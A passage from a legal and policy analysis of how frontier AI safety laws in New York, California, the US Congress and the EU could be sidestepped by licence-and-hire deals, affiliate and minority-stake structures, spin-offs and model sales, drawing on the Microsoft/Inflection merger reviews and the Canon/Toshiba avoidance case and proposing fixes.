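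Microsoft argued that Inflection's employees had each chosen to resign and accept an offer, that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and that some people stayed or went elsewhere. It said that it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued, and that Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone. Legal Era's *European Commission rules against merger analysis of Inflection staff hiring by Microsoft* quotes a public statement in which Microsoft said that hiring talent "promotes competition and should not be treated as a merger".

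The CMA considered the staff and the licence together and found that Microsoft had gained a team with established projects, shared know-how and experience of working together, which it could not have assembled by recruiting people one at a time. At Microsoft, the team continued at least part of Inflection's old business, developing AI products for consumers. The separate job contracts did not change the CMA's view, because Microsoft had made its offers only after Inflection agreed to waive its claims.

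The arrangement to lend engineers back is good evidence for the CMA's view, because an ordinary employer that recruits a few people from a competitor doesn't have to send them back to help run their old company.

The CMA went further than it needed to, saying that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough "even without further assets". It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date so quickly that a model is worth little without people to keep improving it.

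Inflection's UK sales were too small to meet the turnover test, so the CMA relied on share of supply. It measured this by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60 to 70 percent, with Inflection contributing no more than 5 percentage points. The total included ChatGPT because the CMA treated OpenAI's products as Microsoft's for this purpose. Microsoft objected that a group of employees has no share of supply. The CMA responded by using figures for Pi, Inflection's chatbot, from the month before the deal.

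On 4 September 2024, the CMA cleared the deal. Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them, and competitors could easily copy its features.

### The German and EU authorities

Germany's Federal Cartel Office had until recently doubted that it could review this kind of direct hiring, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*. But in its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the office described the hiring and the licence as a de facto takeover of Inflection. Although the price exceeded Germany's €400 million deal-value threshold, the office had to drop the case because Pi had too few German users for Inflection to have substantial operations there.

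Because Microsoft had bought no shares in Inflection, an authority applying the turnover thresholds also had to decide whose sales to count. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) presumes that the German cartel office counted all of Inflection's turnover, because it regarded the staff and contracts as the company's entire competitive potential.

Andreas Mundt, the office's president, has since proposed lowering the deal-value threshold to €300 million and considering a company's potential future operations in Germany. Noerr's *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications* warns that the second change could make the rule less predictable because, although it would suit start-ups like Inflection, almost any successful app might one day have German users.

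The European Commission (2024) also concluded that the deal was a merger. It reasoned that Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and that Inflection had announced it would move to a different business. The deal was below the EU thresholds, so the Commission invited member states to refer it, and seven did. After the Illumina judgment, all seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission announced on 18 September 2024 that it would take no decision.

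The Netherlands was one of the seven. Its competition authority, the ACM, said in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that Microsoft might have removed an innovative newcomer from the market, and asked for the power to call in such deals.

All three authorities therefore treated the arrangement as a merger, although Microsoft had bought no shares in the deal. The number of German users stopped the German office, and the limits on referrals stopped the Commission. An AI law could define a takeover just as broadly and still miss a deal because of a threshold elsewhere in the trigger.

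### The American inquiries

American merger law has traditionally depended on whether legal control of a company or its assets has changed hands, so it is harder to apply to these deals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024, but Hutchinson says that both appear to have stalled after the change of administration.

Interest in these deals has since revived. Wallstreetcn reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency had begun to examine whether companies designed them to avoid review. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate several of the deals, including Nvidia's with Groq.

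On 9 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with the AI startup Groq (Reuters, *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). The department opened its inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It could seek fines but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal (Stanciuc, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, 2026), and it may find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

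Nvidia told PYMNTS, in *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*, that it hadn't acquired Groq, only taken a non-exclusive licence and hired engineers. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported at the time that Groq would continue as an independent company under a new chief executive. Stanciuc points out that both statements can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before. The department would have to show that the deal worked as a merger, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control.

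Nvidia made the Poolside deal in August, while this inquiry was under way. It was either confident of its legal position or thought the deal's structure was worth the risk.

### Who owes the duties when the model was licensed

The state AI laws cover a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and they count only that person's own compute. Suppose Alder, the research lab with $3 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, makes a license-and-hire deal with Elm, a software company with $20 billion in yearly revenue that has never trained a frontier model. Elm pays Alder $600 million for a non-exclusive license that includes the weights, and hires 90 of Alder's 100 researchers.

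| What Elm does next | Compute Elm uses | Is Elm a frontier developer under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs Alder's model unchanged | None | No |
| Trains Alder's model further | 5 × 10^25 | No, on a literal reading |
| Finishes another model, on which Alder had used 9 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | No, on a literal reading |
| Trains a new model with the hired team | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes, from the day training starts |

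Elm's new researchers trained Alder's model while they were Alder's employees, on computing that Alder paid for, so a court would probably find that Alder trained it. Elm could therefore offer the model to millions of customers without publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. New York's "acting in concert" wording would help less here than with a split training run, because a company that only runs a finished model does no training.

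The EU's one-third rule would lead to a different result for the unfinished model. Elm's 6 × 10^25 operations are two-thirds of what Alder had used, so Elm would become the provider. If Elm instead trained Alder's finished model further, its operations would be only a quarter of what Alder had used, and Alder would remain the provider.

If Elm had already trained a frontier model, as several of the real buyers may have, its revenue would make it a large frontier developer. It would then need a safety framework, but it could argue that the framework didn't have to cover a model that another company had trained.

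The law works much better when only the team moves. Elm has all the duties of a large developer as soon as it starts a new run that it intends to take above 10^26 operations. Nvidia would have the same duties if it used Poolside's software and staff to train a frontier model.

### What happens to the company left behind

Alder remains a frontier developer because the phrase "has trained" sets no time limit. In New York it must still report critical safety incidents. But Alder may never learn of an incident in Elm's service unless the licence requires Elm to tell it.

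Alder may also struggle to deal with problems in its own service, since its ten remaining researchers would have trouble testing the model again or explaining a strange result. Inflection had to rely on engineers lent by Microsoft, and five months after the deal it began limiting free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its computing capacity.

The deal could push Alder into the large tier. If the $600 million licence fee counts as revenue for 2026, Alder passes the $500 million threshold and owes the heavier duties throughout 2027, then drops out of the tier in January 2028. During 2027, the law would require a full safety framework from Alder, which has lost 90 percent of its researchers, and nothing from the company that hired them.

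The parties could avoid even that by splitting the price. If Elm paid $450 million for the licence and $150 million for new shares in Alder, Alder's revenue would be $453 million. Alder might also persuade its auditors that a one-off licence of its main asset isn't revenue from its normal business. The real deals already combine licence fees, waivers and investments, so this split wouldn't look unusual.

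Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the fee would have a longer effect. Alder stayed out of the large tier only because its revenue was low, and the fee would remain in the 36-month total for three years. Alder's past spending would keep it above the $1 billion spending threshold for about two years, even if it stopped training. It is unclear whether Elm's $600 million would count as AI development spending, because the bill's list of activities doesn't clearly include paying for a model that another company has already trained. A spending trigger should count such payments, or a company could buy a frontier model without the price counting as AI spending.

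The gap is widest if Alder closes. Its investors have their money back and may see no reason to continue. Elm would still be running the model, but the only company that had trained it would no longer exist, and the definitions don't name a successor.

### Duties that follow the weights

The most direct fix is to give a company that receives a frontier model's weights under a private licence the same duties as the company that trained the model. The recipient's revenue would determine whether the heavier duties apply, so Elm would be a large frontier developer from the day Alder delivered the weights. This rule would be fairly easy to enforce because the contract will list what Alder delivered and when.

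The rule would need exceptions for cloud companies that store weights for their customers and for outside testers who receive a copy for a few weeks, since neither decides how the public uses the model. Models that anyone can download also need separate treatment, because otherwise everyone with a copy would count as a frontier developer.

That exception creates another gap. If Alder had already published its weights, Elm could hire the team, download the model and have no obligations for it. Elm could also distil the licensed model into a smaller one and delete the original, so the compute count would still have to include teacher models.

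### Duties on whoever operates the model

A second approach puts the duties on the company that operates the model, meaning the one that can change its safeguards, decide who has access and switch it off. In the example, Elm is the operator whenever it runs the model, whether it licensed or downloaded the weights. A customer that sends questions to Elm's service isn't an operator, and neither is a cloud company that rents Elm the machines.

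An operator rule has the advantage that Elm can block a user who misuses the model or withdraw the service, while Alder can't. The rule also still works if Alder closes.

The duty is too broad. Thousands of companies have more than $500 million in sales, and some will run a downloaded frontier model on their own servers to summarise documents. Making each of them write a catastrophic-risk framework would bring back the problem with counting a retailer's total revenue. The duty could be limited to operators that offer the model to outside users, modify it substantially, or received it under a private licence. That would exempt a bank using a public model for its own paperwork but still cover Elm.

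Operators also lack information. Elm may know little about tests that Alder ran a year earlier, particularly if the people who ran them are among the ten who stayed. The law should require the licensor to provide its test results, incident history and a list of known weaknesses when it hands over the weights. Alder should remain responsible for the accuracy of those records and for any service it continues to run. Before closing, Alder should name the company that has taken over its duties or confirm that it has deleted the model.

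The operator rule is the better main rule because it doesn't depend on how a company obtained the model. The delivery of weights is still useful for setting the date when a private licensee's duties begin.

### Notice when a team moves

A regulator would not learn from either rule that a lab had lost its staff. A separate rule could require the lab to notify the regulator when it signs a licence, waiver or similar agreement with a company that is hiring its researchers, or when more than half the people who trained or tested its latest frontier model leave within six months. Alder would meet both conditions. The lab would state in the notice who is now responsible for the model and whether the lab can still carry out its duties.

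The share of a developer's staff hired away matters more than the number. Nvidia offered jobs to 109 people at Poolside, whose chief executive had said that fewer than 115 people worked there in engineering and research. The departure of 109 people from a lab with several thousand researchers might mean very little.

Microsoft's argument about the labour market is strong. Researchers should be able to change jobs, and California, where many AI companies are based, already voids most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. The freedom to leave is also a safeguard, because researchers who think their employer is careless can move to a more careful one, and the threat of losing staff gives employers a reason to listen.

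For that reason, the companies should have the duty to notify, and nobody's start date should depend on it. Merger review would be a bad model because it could make several dozen people wait months to start a job. The CMA cleared Microsoft's deal five and a half months after the announcement. Companies can notify an AI regulator a few weeks after the move, and the notice doesn't have to name anyone below the most senior level.

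Elm also shouldn't be held responsible for Alder's model merely because it hired the people who trained it. Without the weights, Elm couldn't monitor the model or shut it down. Such a rule might also discourage companies from hiring experienced safety researchers, because each hire could make them liable for a former employer's model.

Companies could stay below the notice threshold by spreading job offers over a year. The agreement between the companies is the better trigger because the buyer will probably still want the licence and the waiver in writing before it pays.

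## Corporate restructuring: affiliates, minority stakes and transferred models

A license-and-hire deal moves a lab's people and technology without changing who owns the lab. A company can also change who owns a lab while the lab's researchers, chips and models stay where they are. Whether that takes the lab outside a trigger depends on which companies' figures the law combines.

The first version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) applied its $100 million spending test to each company separately and didn't mention affiliates. A group could therefore have trained a large model in one subsidiary and distilled the model it sold in another. If the second subsidiary had spent only $20 million, it would have had no duties under the act, and the state's best counterargument would have been that the two were "acting in concert".

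The amended Act, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), adds the revenue of affiliates, including those linked by control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". This covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, regardless of how many holding companies are between them, but the Act does not define control.

### What control can mean

The plainest meaning of control is a majority of the votes, which isn't the same as a majority of the shares. A founder who owns 15 percent of a company, in shares that carry ten votes each, has almost 64 percent of the votes if the other shares carry one. Control can also come from board rights, as when a 30 percent shareholder may appoint three of the five directors, or from a contract, if a lab depends on one supplier for its chips and the supplier can cut it off.

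American securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. New York's definition of an affiliate closely follows the securities wording, so a court might well adopt the securities definition of control.

New York could also settle the question by regulation. The amended Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. Vivek Mohan, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, expects that choice to bring a "supervisory mindset" much closer to a banking regulator's, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Bank regulators routinely deal with questions of control. Federal law, for example, treats a company that can vote 25 percent of a bank's shares as controlling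 it. In California, by contrast, only the Legislature can change the definitions.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a narrower definition, perhaps by accident. It omits the word "directly", so an affiliate is an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled that way, or shares a controller with the other entity in the same way. Suppose a retailer with $30 billion in sales directly owns all of a lab with $20 million in revenue. Read literally, the two aren't affiliates, so the lab is below the $50 million revenue floor and outside the large tier. If the retailer owned the lab through a holding company, they would be affiliates.

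The contrary reading is that Congress can't have meant to cover distant subsidiaries and exempt close ones. Courts try to avoid absurd results, and the drafters probably made a mistake when they shortened the usual formula. The U.S. House of Representatives text supports this reading because it makes an emergency order binding on "each affiliate" of a developer, and an order that bound a subsidiary's subsidiary but not the subsidiary itself would be useless. But courts start from a law's wording, and they have more reason to read it narrowly when it carries penalties of up to $1 million a day. The government would probably win a lawsuit over the definition, but adding "directly or" to the bill would prevent the lawsuit.

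### One lab under four tests

Suppose an AI business has split into two companies. Linden Research trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its only revenue is the $40 million a year that Linden Sales pays for the right to sell access to the model. Linden Sales receives $700 million a year from customers. The founders own 51 percent of Linden Research, and a staff trust owns 51 percent of Linden Sales. Oak, a cloud company with $30 billion in revenue, owns the other 49 percent of both.

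| Test | Revenue the law would add together | Total | Is Linden Research large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | Linden Research only | $40 million | No |
| Control by contract | Linden Research and Linden Sales, if the licence lets one run the other | At least $700 million | Yes |
| Material influence | Both Linden companies and Oak | Over $30 billion | Yes |
| Acting in concert | Both Linden companies, if they follow a common plan | At least $700 million | Yes |

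Under the majority test, the two Linden companies have different controllers, so neither is the other's affiliate. If Oak increased its stake in Linden Research from 49 to 51 percent, the total would rise from $40 million to over $30 billion. The test therefore gives companies a strong incentive to keep their stakes at 49 percent.

Whether the contract test is met depends on the terms of the licence. If Linden Research can set the sales company's prices, approve its budget and end the agreement at a month's notice, it is in effect directing the sales company's business. An ordinary distribution agreement wouldn't give it that much control.

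Material influence easily covers Linden Research, because a 49 percent holder can block any decision that needs three-quarters of the votes. But it would also cover a small independent lab in which Oak held a much smaller stake and had some say in decisions. The revenue test is meant to measure what a developer can afford, and a minority investor has no obligation to pay for the lab's safety staff. Developers would also struggle to tell whether they were covered.

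The last test comes from New York's definition of a "person", which includes any "group of persons acting in concert". If the two Linden companies form such a group, the group can be the frontier developer even though the companies have separate owners. The Act doesn't define "acting in concert", but a court would presumably want evidence of a shared plan, such as emails about splitting the business to stay under $500 million. Otherwise every lab would form a group with its cloud supplier. The Act also doesn't specify which member of the group must publish the framework or pay the fine. If Oak helped to plan the split, the state could argue that it belongs to the group too.

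A reasonable definition would treat a company as controlling a lab if it can direct the lab's policies through votes, board seats or contracts. It would presume control from a voting stake of 25 percent or more unless the lab can show otherwise. Linden Research would have to show that Oak's stake does not give Oak control. It could point to the founders' majority, but it would also have to disclose its contracts to the state.

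### How the British authority judged four AI partnerships

The CMA's reviews of several partnerships between AI labs and cloud companies are the best evidence of how hard these questions are. British merger law recognises three levels of control, which in ascending order are material influence, de facto control (control in practice) and legal control. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* explains that an investor that moves up a level can create a new merger for the CMA to review.

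Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was its largest investor, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). It had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing and held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property, which OpenAI could also use. Yet Microsoft couldn't appoint a director, and its voting rights covered little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor.

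In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft. He returned four days later. The UK Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation that December because it thought Microsoft might have played an important part in his return, and that this might show Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it.

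The CMA took 15 months to conclude, in March 2025, that Microsoft had held a high level of material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but didn't control its commercial policy. It admitted that there was no "bright line" between material influence and control. One reason for its conclusion was that the companies had changed their contract in January 2025, leaving Microsoft with only a right of first refusal over most new computing capacity. Nothing suggests that they did this to influence the decision, but it shows that partners can change their classification while a regulator is still reviewing it.

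By then the CMA could no longer act on the original 2019 deal because its time limit had passed. Its staff hadn't thought the deal worth investigating that year because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. Six months before deciding that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI, the CMA had counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share in the Inflection case. The two positions are compatible because material influence is enough for some purposes but not others. However, a developer that asked whether it belonged to a larger group would get different answers depending on the purpose.

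Google's partnership with Anthropic looked weaker. Google held non-voting shares and loans convertible only into more non-voting shares, and its agreements to supply computing and distribute Anthropic's models were not exclusive. It also had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, though the CMA noted that other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) examined votes, board seats, supply, funding and many internal documents, and found no material influence.

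Google's consultation rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, so a shareholder register wouldn't have revealed them. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's own partnership with Anthropic.

The CMA closed the Amazon case in September 2024, according to Data Phoenix's *The UK's CMA closed its investigation on the Alphabet Google Anthropic partnership*. It never decided whether Amazon had material influence, and did not need to, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together had less than 25 percent of any supply in Britain (Competition Intelligence, 2024). The CMA said that consultation and advice rights like Amazon's could, in principle, help to establish influence. In a fourth case, it accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over the French lab Mistral, according to Weil.

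All four partnerships combined money, computing and commercial rights, yet the CMA found influence in one, found none in two, and left the fourth open. The CMA could demand internal documents and had months to read them. A developer applying New York's affiliate rule would make the same judgement on its own, with a strong incentive to decide that its partner is not an affiliate. OpenAI and Anthropic each have revenue far above $500 million, so the state laws cover them whether or not their partners count as affiliates. The classification matters for a lab like Alder, which has a rich cloud partner and almost no sales.

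The CMA was also asking about commercial policy. For a safety law, it matters more whether a partner can stop a training run, delay a release or see the test results. A cloud company that supplies all of a lab's chips may be able to stop a training run without owning any shares in the lab.

### Spin-offs and joint ventures

In a spin-off, a company puts part of its business into a new company and gives the new shares to its existing shareholders. Suppose a listed software company with $20 billion in revenue spins off its AI lab, and no shareholder owns more than 5 percent. Right after the spin-off, the same people own both companies, but nobody controls either, so the two are probably not affiliates.

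The new company also has no past revenue or spending, and it hasn't trained a model, because its former parent did the training. If it spends $40 million a month, it will take 25 months to reach the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, even if its parent had spent several billion on the same researchers. Under the state laws, it becomes a frontier developer when it starts its first training run above 10^26 operations, but it doesn't count as a large one until its own revenue passes $500 million.

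A lab that separates from its parent might argue that it left the large tier immediately. New York counts what a developer "together with its affiliates" earned in the preceding calendar year, but doesn't specify whether this means its affiliates then or now. If it means current affiliates, a lab that separates in December can ignore its former parent's revenue from January.

Because a parent company loses the lab in a spin-off, it is more likely to do one for other reasons, and take the lab outside the law as a side effect, than to do one to avoid writing a safety framework. Whatever the motive, the remedy is a predecessor clause, under which a company that takes over a lab also takes over its history of computing, revenue and spending. The New York Act and the July federal text both mention predecessors where they require lists of former owners, but not in their triggers.

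Joint ventures are harder to cover with a majority test. If two companies split a lab equally and each has $10 billion in revenue, neither has a majority. New York's definition of a person includes a joint venture, so the lab itself can be a developer, but that doesn't settle whether the owners' revenue counts. EU merger law has dealt with this for years, and in the cement case the Commission counted both owners of the joint company. An AI law could do the same by treating any owner that can veto the lab's budget or business plan as a controller.

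A joint venture can also own the computers a lab uses. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX set up the Stargate Project with an initial $100 billion to build infrastructure for OpenAI. If a smaller lab did something similar and the venture wasn't its affiliate, the lab's spending would include the rent it paid but not the cost of building the data centre.

A developer could also avoid regulation by working through a university. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are engaged in academic research. If a company paid a university to train a model and then licensed it, the university would claim the exemption and the company would say it had not trained the model. Because the exemption applies only "to the extent" that the work is academic research, the state could challenge a plainly commercial arrangement, but the commercial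 purpose would be difficult to prove if professors published papers about the model.

### Foreign companies and moving out of reach

New York's Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A lab that moves its offices to New Jersey is still covered if New Yorkers use its chatbot, and so is a foreign developer with customers in the state. The EU's AI Act likewise covers companies outside the EU that put their models on the EU market.

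Bradford Newman, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that some companies may choose to leave places with burdensome rules. A lab with a popular product would have to turn away millions of customers to do this. A lab that uses its model only in-house would have to keep all its staff and servers out of New York. That may be difficult, because one researcher logging in from Brooklyn could arguably mean that the model is operating "in part" in New York.

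The affiliate rule has no territorial limit, so a foreign parent's revenue counts. The state may struggle to check that revenue, particularly if the parent is private and publishes no accounts. The rule may not cover a foreign ministry, because New York's list of persons includes "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that government bodies aren't persons and so can't be affiliates. A state-owned investment company probably is a person, because the list includes companies of every kind.

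The July federal text may not cover spending abroad. It counts money "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and another country. If a lab's French subsidiary rents French computers from a French company, the lab could argue that the rent doesn't count. The government would answer that Congress uses this phrase throughout the bill only to establish its constitutional power to legislate, and that the model trained on those computers is for sale in America. That is a good answer, but the bill could avoid the dispute by counting all spending by the developer and its affiliates, wherever it occurs.

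### Selling the model

Under the amended New York Act, the company that trained a model keeps the duties for it whether it licenses the model or sells it outright. After a sale, however, the company no longer has the weights and can't change the model or switch it off.

New York's first text had a clause covering transferred models. If a developer transferred its full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the buyer became the large developer, whatever its size, and took on the duties from then on. Lawmakers repealed the clause along with the rest of the text when they adopted California's definitions in March 2026.

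The clause sensibly ensured that either the seller or the buyer always had the duties. A seller that kept any rights, even the right to use the model in its own offices, stayed responsible. But a buyer could therefore avoid the duties by leaving the seller with one minor right, and a seller that wanted to be free of a troublesome model could transfer everything to a shell company with no staff or money. Lawmakers who revive the clause should put the duties on the model's operator and keep the seller responsible until the buyer has shown that it can carry them out.

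New York's penalty for operating without a disclosure statement might apply to a buyer, but the buyer would have a good defence. The penalty covers "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement. However, the Act never defines a large frontier model, and it requires only large frontier developers to file.

Affiliation also affects what a developer has to know about a model that someone else has modified. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) reproduces the memorandum Governor Kathy Hochul issued when she signed the first text in December 2025. According to the memorandum, if an "unaffiliated third party" has modified the model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of its own knowledge. A developer that wanted to know less could therefore have the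 model modified by a company in which it held a 49 percent stake.

The FRONTIER Act's July text has the most thorough language on successors of any of these texts, but it covers a model after a sale only in an emergency. If the Commerce Secretary suspends a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the order binds the developer, its affiliates, and their successors and assigns (those who take over their business or rights). It also binds anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. The order covers modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, new models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs. Violations can cost $10 million a day.

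Under ordinary circumstances, the July text would have left the buyer of a model with no transparency duties. Its ban on new state rules protected any "artificial intelligence developer", which included a company that merely owned a model, but its own duties applied only to companies that had trained one. The gap would recur if Congress returned to overriding state law without using the same definition for both the ban and the duties.

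### What owners have to disclose

From January 2027, New York will require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more, which means naming the real owner rather than a nominee who holds the shares on paper.

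The statement must also list anyone who owned 5 percent or more of the company or its predecessors in the past five years, which makes it useful against structural evasion. If a company sells most of its lab to friendly investors and keeps 40 percent, the statement lists both the old and new owners, and a regulator can ask what changed.

The rule is much weaker for listed companies, which need to name only owners of 50 percent or more. If Linden Research were listed and covered, it wouldn't have to mention Oak's 49 percent stake. The Act also doesn't require companies to disclose the contracts through which one company can influence another, such as exclusive computing agreements or side letters like Google's. The state office can add to the required information, so it could require these contracts without a new law.

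A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes or the information changes materially. The July federal text copied most of this but required renewal every year and set the penalty at $10,000 a day, compared with New York's $1,000. A New York developer could go a year without filing for $365,000 in penalties, plus any share of the office's running costs that it owed. Mohan still expects the department to enforce the filing rule vigorously. California doesn't require a statement.

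The main weakness is that the duty binds only developers already in the large tier. Linden Research, which believes that its revenue is $40 million, would file nothing, so the state wouldn't learn that Oak owns 49 percent of both Linden companies, which it would need to know to judge whether Linden Research is large. New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements under its rulemaking power, but a court might hold that it can't extend this one to smaller developers when the Legislature chose not to. An amendment could require the statement from every company that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, since a company that can afford a training run of that size can afford to list its shareholders and main contracts.

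## Anti-avoidance rules: how a regulator can look through a structure

Suppose New York obtained emails showing that Linden's owners had split it into two companies to stay under the $500 million threshold. The state would still need a legal basis for treating the two companies as one. An affiliate definition provides that basis only if the companies share a controller, but an anti-avoidance rule can provide it even if they don't.

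Mechanical anti-avoidance rules add the parts of an arrangement together whenever certain facts are present, and the regulator has to prove only those facts. General anti-avoidance rules disregard any step that a company took to escape the law, whatever its form, so the regulator usually has to prove why the company took it.

### Adding the parts back together

EU merger law treats two or more deals between the same parties within two years as a single deal made on the date of the last one. Suppose a large company buys a business in three parts, each with €90 million in EU sales. Each part is below even the lower EU threshold of €100 million, but their combined sales of €270 million pass the €250 million threshold. The Commission needs only the contracts and their dates to show that the rule applies.

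A buyer can avoid this rule by waiting 25 months. The rule also covers buyers that aren't trying to evade review, such as one that buys a division, likes it and buys another from the same seller a year later. The rule only requires that buyer to notify a deal it could otherwise have closed without review.

American merger rules also add some purchases together, but the FTC's *§ 801.90* (2010) describes a sale that this doesn't cover. A company sells twenty separately incorporated hardware stores to one buyer through five $12 million contracts, completed on five successive days. The adding-up rule doesn't apply because the stores sold on Monday no longer belong to the seller on Tuesday. The general rule in § 801.90 treats the contracts as one $60 million sale, which is above the example's $50 million threshold.

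California nearly adopted a mechanical rule for AI models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have treated a company as a developer if the company fine-tuned another firm's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The rule would have covered Elm, which trained Alder's licensed model with a further 5 × 10^25 operations, without anyone having to ask why Elm chose a licence. But Elm could have avoided the rule by stopping at 2.9 × 10^25.

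### The American rule on avoidance devices

Under § 801.90, the merger authorities ignore any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" their duty to file, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The government must prove that the companies chose the structure to avoid or delay a filing, and that the deal was in substance one they had to report.

The best-known case concerns Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment subsidiary in 2016. Toshiba had overstated its profits by billions of dollars and needed to record the money from a sale before its financial year ended on 31 March. By early March, too little time was left for merger reviews. According to the complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019), the two companies then did the following:

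- They had a law firm set up a new company, MS Holding, with about $300 in capital.
- Toshiba divided its ownership of the subsidiary into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and a set of options to acquire ordinary shares.
- MS Holding bought all the voting shares for about $900.
- Canon paid about $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options.
- In December, after the reviews had finished, Canon used the options, at a cost of about one dollar, and took formal control.

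On paper, neither purchase in March required a filing. To find the real buyer, the government looked at who had beneficial ownership, meaning who would gain or lose as the business grew or shrank, who controlled the votes and who could sell. MS Holding would receive a fixed price however the business performed. Canon couldn't get its money back even if a regulator blocked the deal, and it announced in March that it was making the business its subsidiary.

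Toshiba had an honest commercial reason to hurry, but FTC staff explained that this was no defence because the benefit Toshiba wanted came directly from delaying the filing. The structure wouldn't have been an avoidance device if it had saved tax for reasons unrelated to the filing and the delay had been a side effect.

The government sought at least $6.36 million from each company, which is $40,000 a day for 159 days. The companies settled for $2.5 million each without admitting a violation. Their combined payment was less than a tenth of one percent of the purchase price, and Toshiba had received its money on time. A company facing a penalty that small might reasonably decide to break the rule and pay.

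The evidence was also unusually good. The companies had admitted that merger reviews would prevent them from completing an ordinary purchase before the end of March, and they had helped choose the people who ran MS Holding. This was the first penalty case under § 801.90 in several years, perhaps because companies rarely use such devices or because the authorities can rarely prove that they have.

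### When the structure is genuine

Proof that a company meant to avoid reporting isn't enough if the underlying deal doesn't have to be reported. A buyer can deliberately stop buying shares just below the reporting threshold, and FTC staff accept that this is legal because the purchase is what it appears to be.

This will matter if the authorities use the rule against licence-and-hire deals. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, warned companies in January against using "creative deal structures" to avoid notification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The government would still have to show that the hires, the licence and any side agreements together amounted to a purchase the companies had to report. MLex (2026) reported in June that the FTC was studying whether its existing tools were enough for these deals.

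The same limit would apply in AI law. Suppose the company with $900 million in sales moves its lab into a new firm, sells control to friendly investors and keeps 40 percent. If it has promised to buy the investors out at a fixed price, the investors are in much the same position as MS Holding, and a rule like § 801.90 would let the state treat the company as the real owner. If the investors paid a fair price, bear the losses and run the lab themselves, control really has changed, and the rule wouldn't help the state even if the state had an email saying that the sale was meant to avoid the law.

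A purpose test also leaves honest companies unsure of their position. A company can pay a special dividend before it is sold, which moves cash to its owners and lowers the price. A $150 million company that paid out $20 million would sell for about $130 million, just under the current reporting threshold. In 2003, FTC staff advised that such dividends could never be avoidance devices, but they later withdrew the advice. In a published informal interpretation, the FTC accepted an investor's plan to move shares into a trust because the transfer wasn't a sham, even though the investor partly wanted to keep other holdings off the filing form. A company reading that interpretation alongside the staff's comments on Canon would struggle to tell how much its motives matter.

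### Apple's five app stores

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose online services connect businesses with consumers. The Act presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company could therefore try to stay below these thresholds by dividing one service into several.

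Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which Prighter's *Anti-circumvention* page reproduces, forbids companies to split a service by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means to get around the Act's quantitative thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper. If it only suspects a split, it can demand any information it needs to find out.

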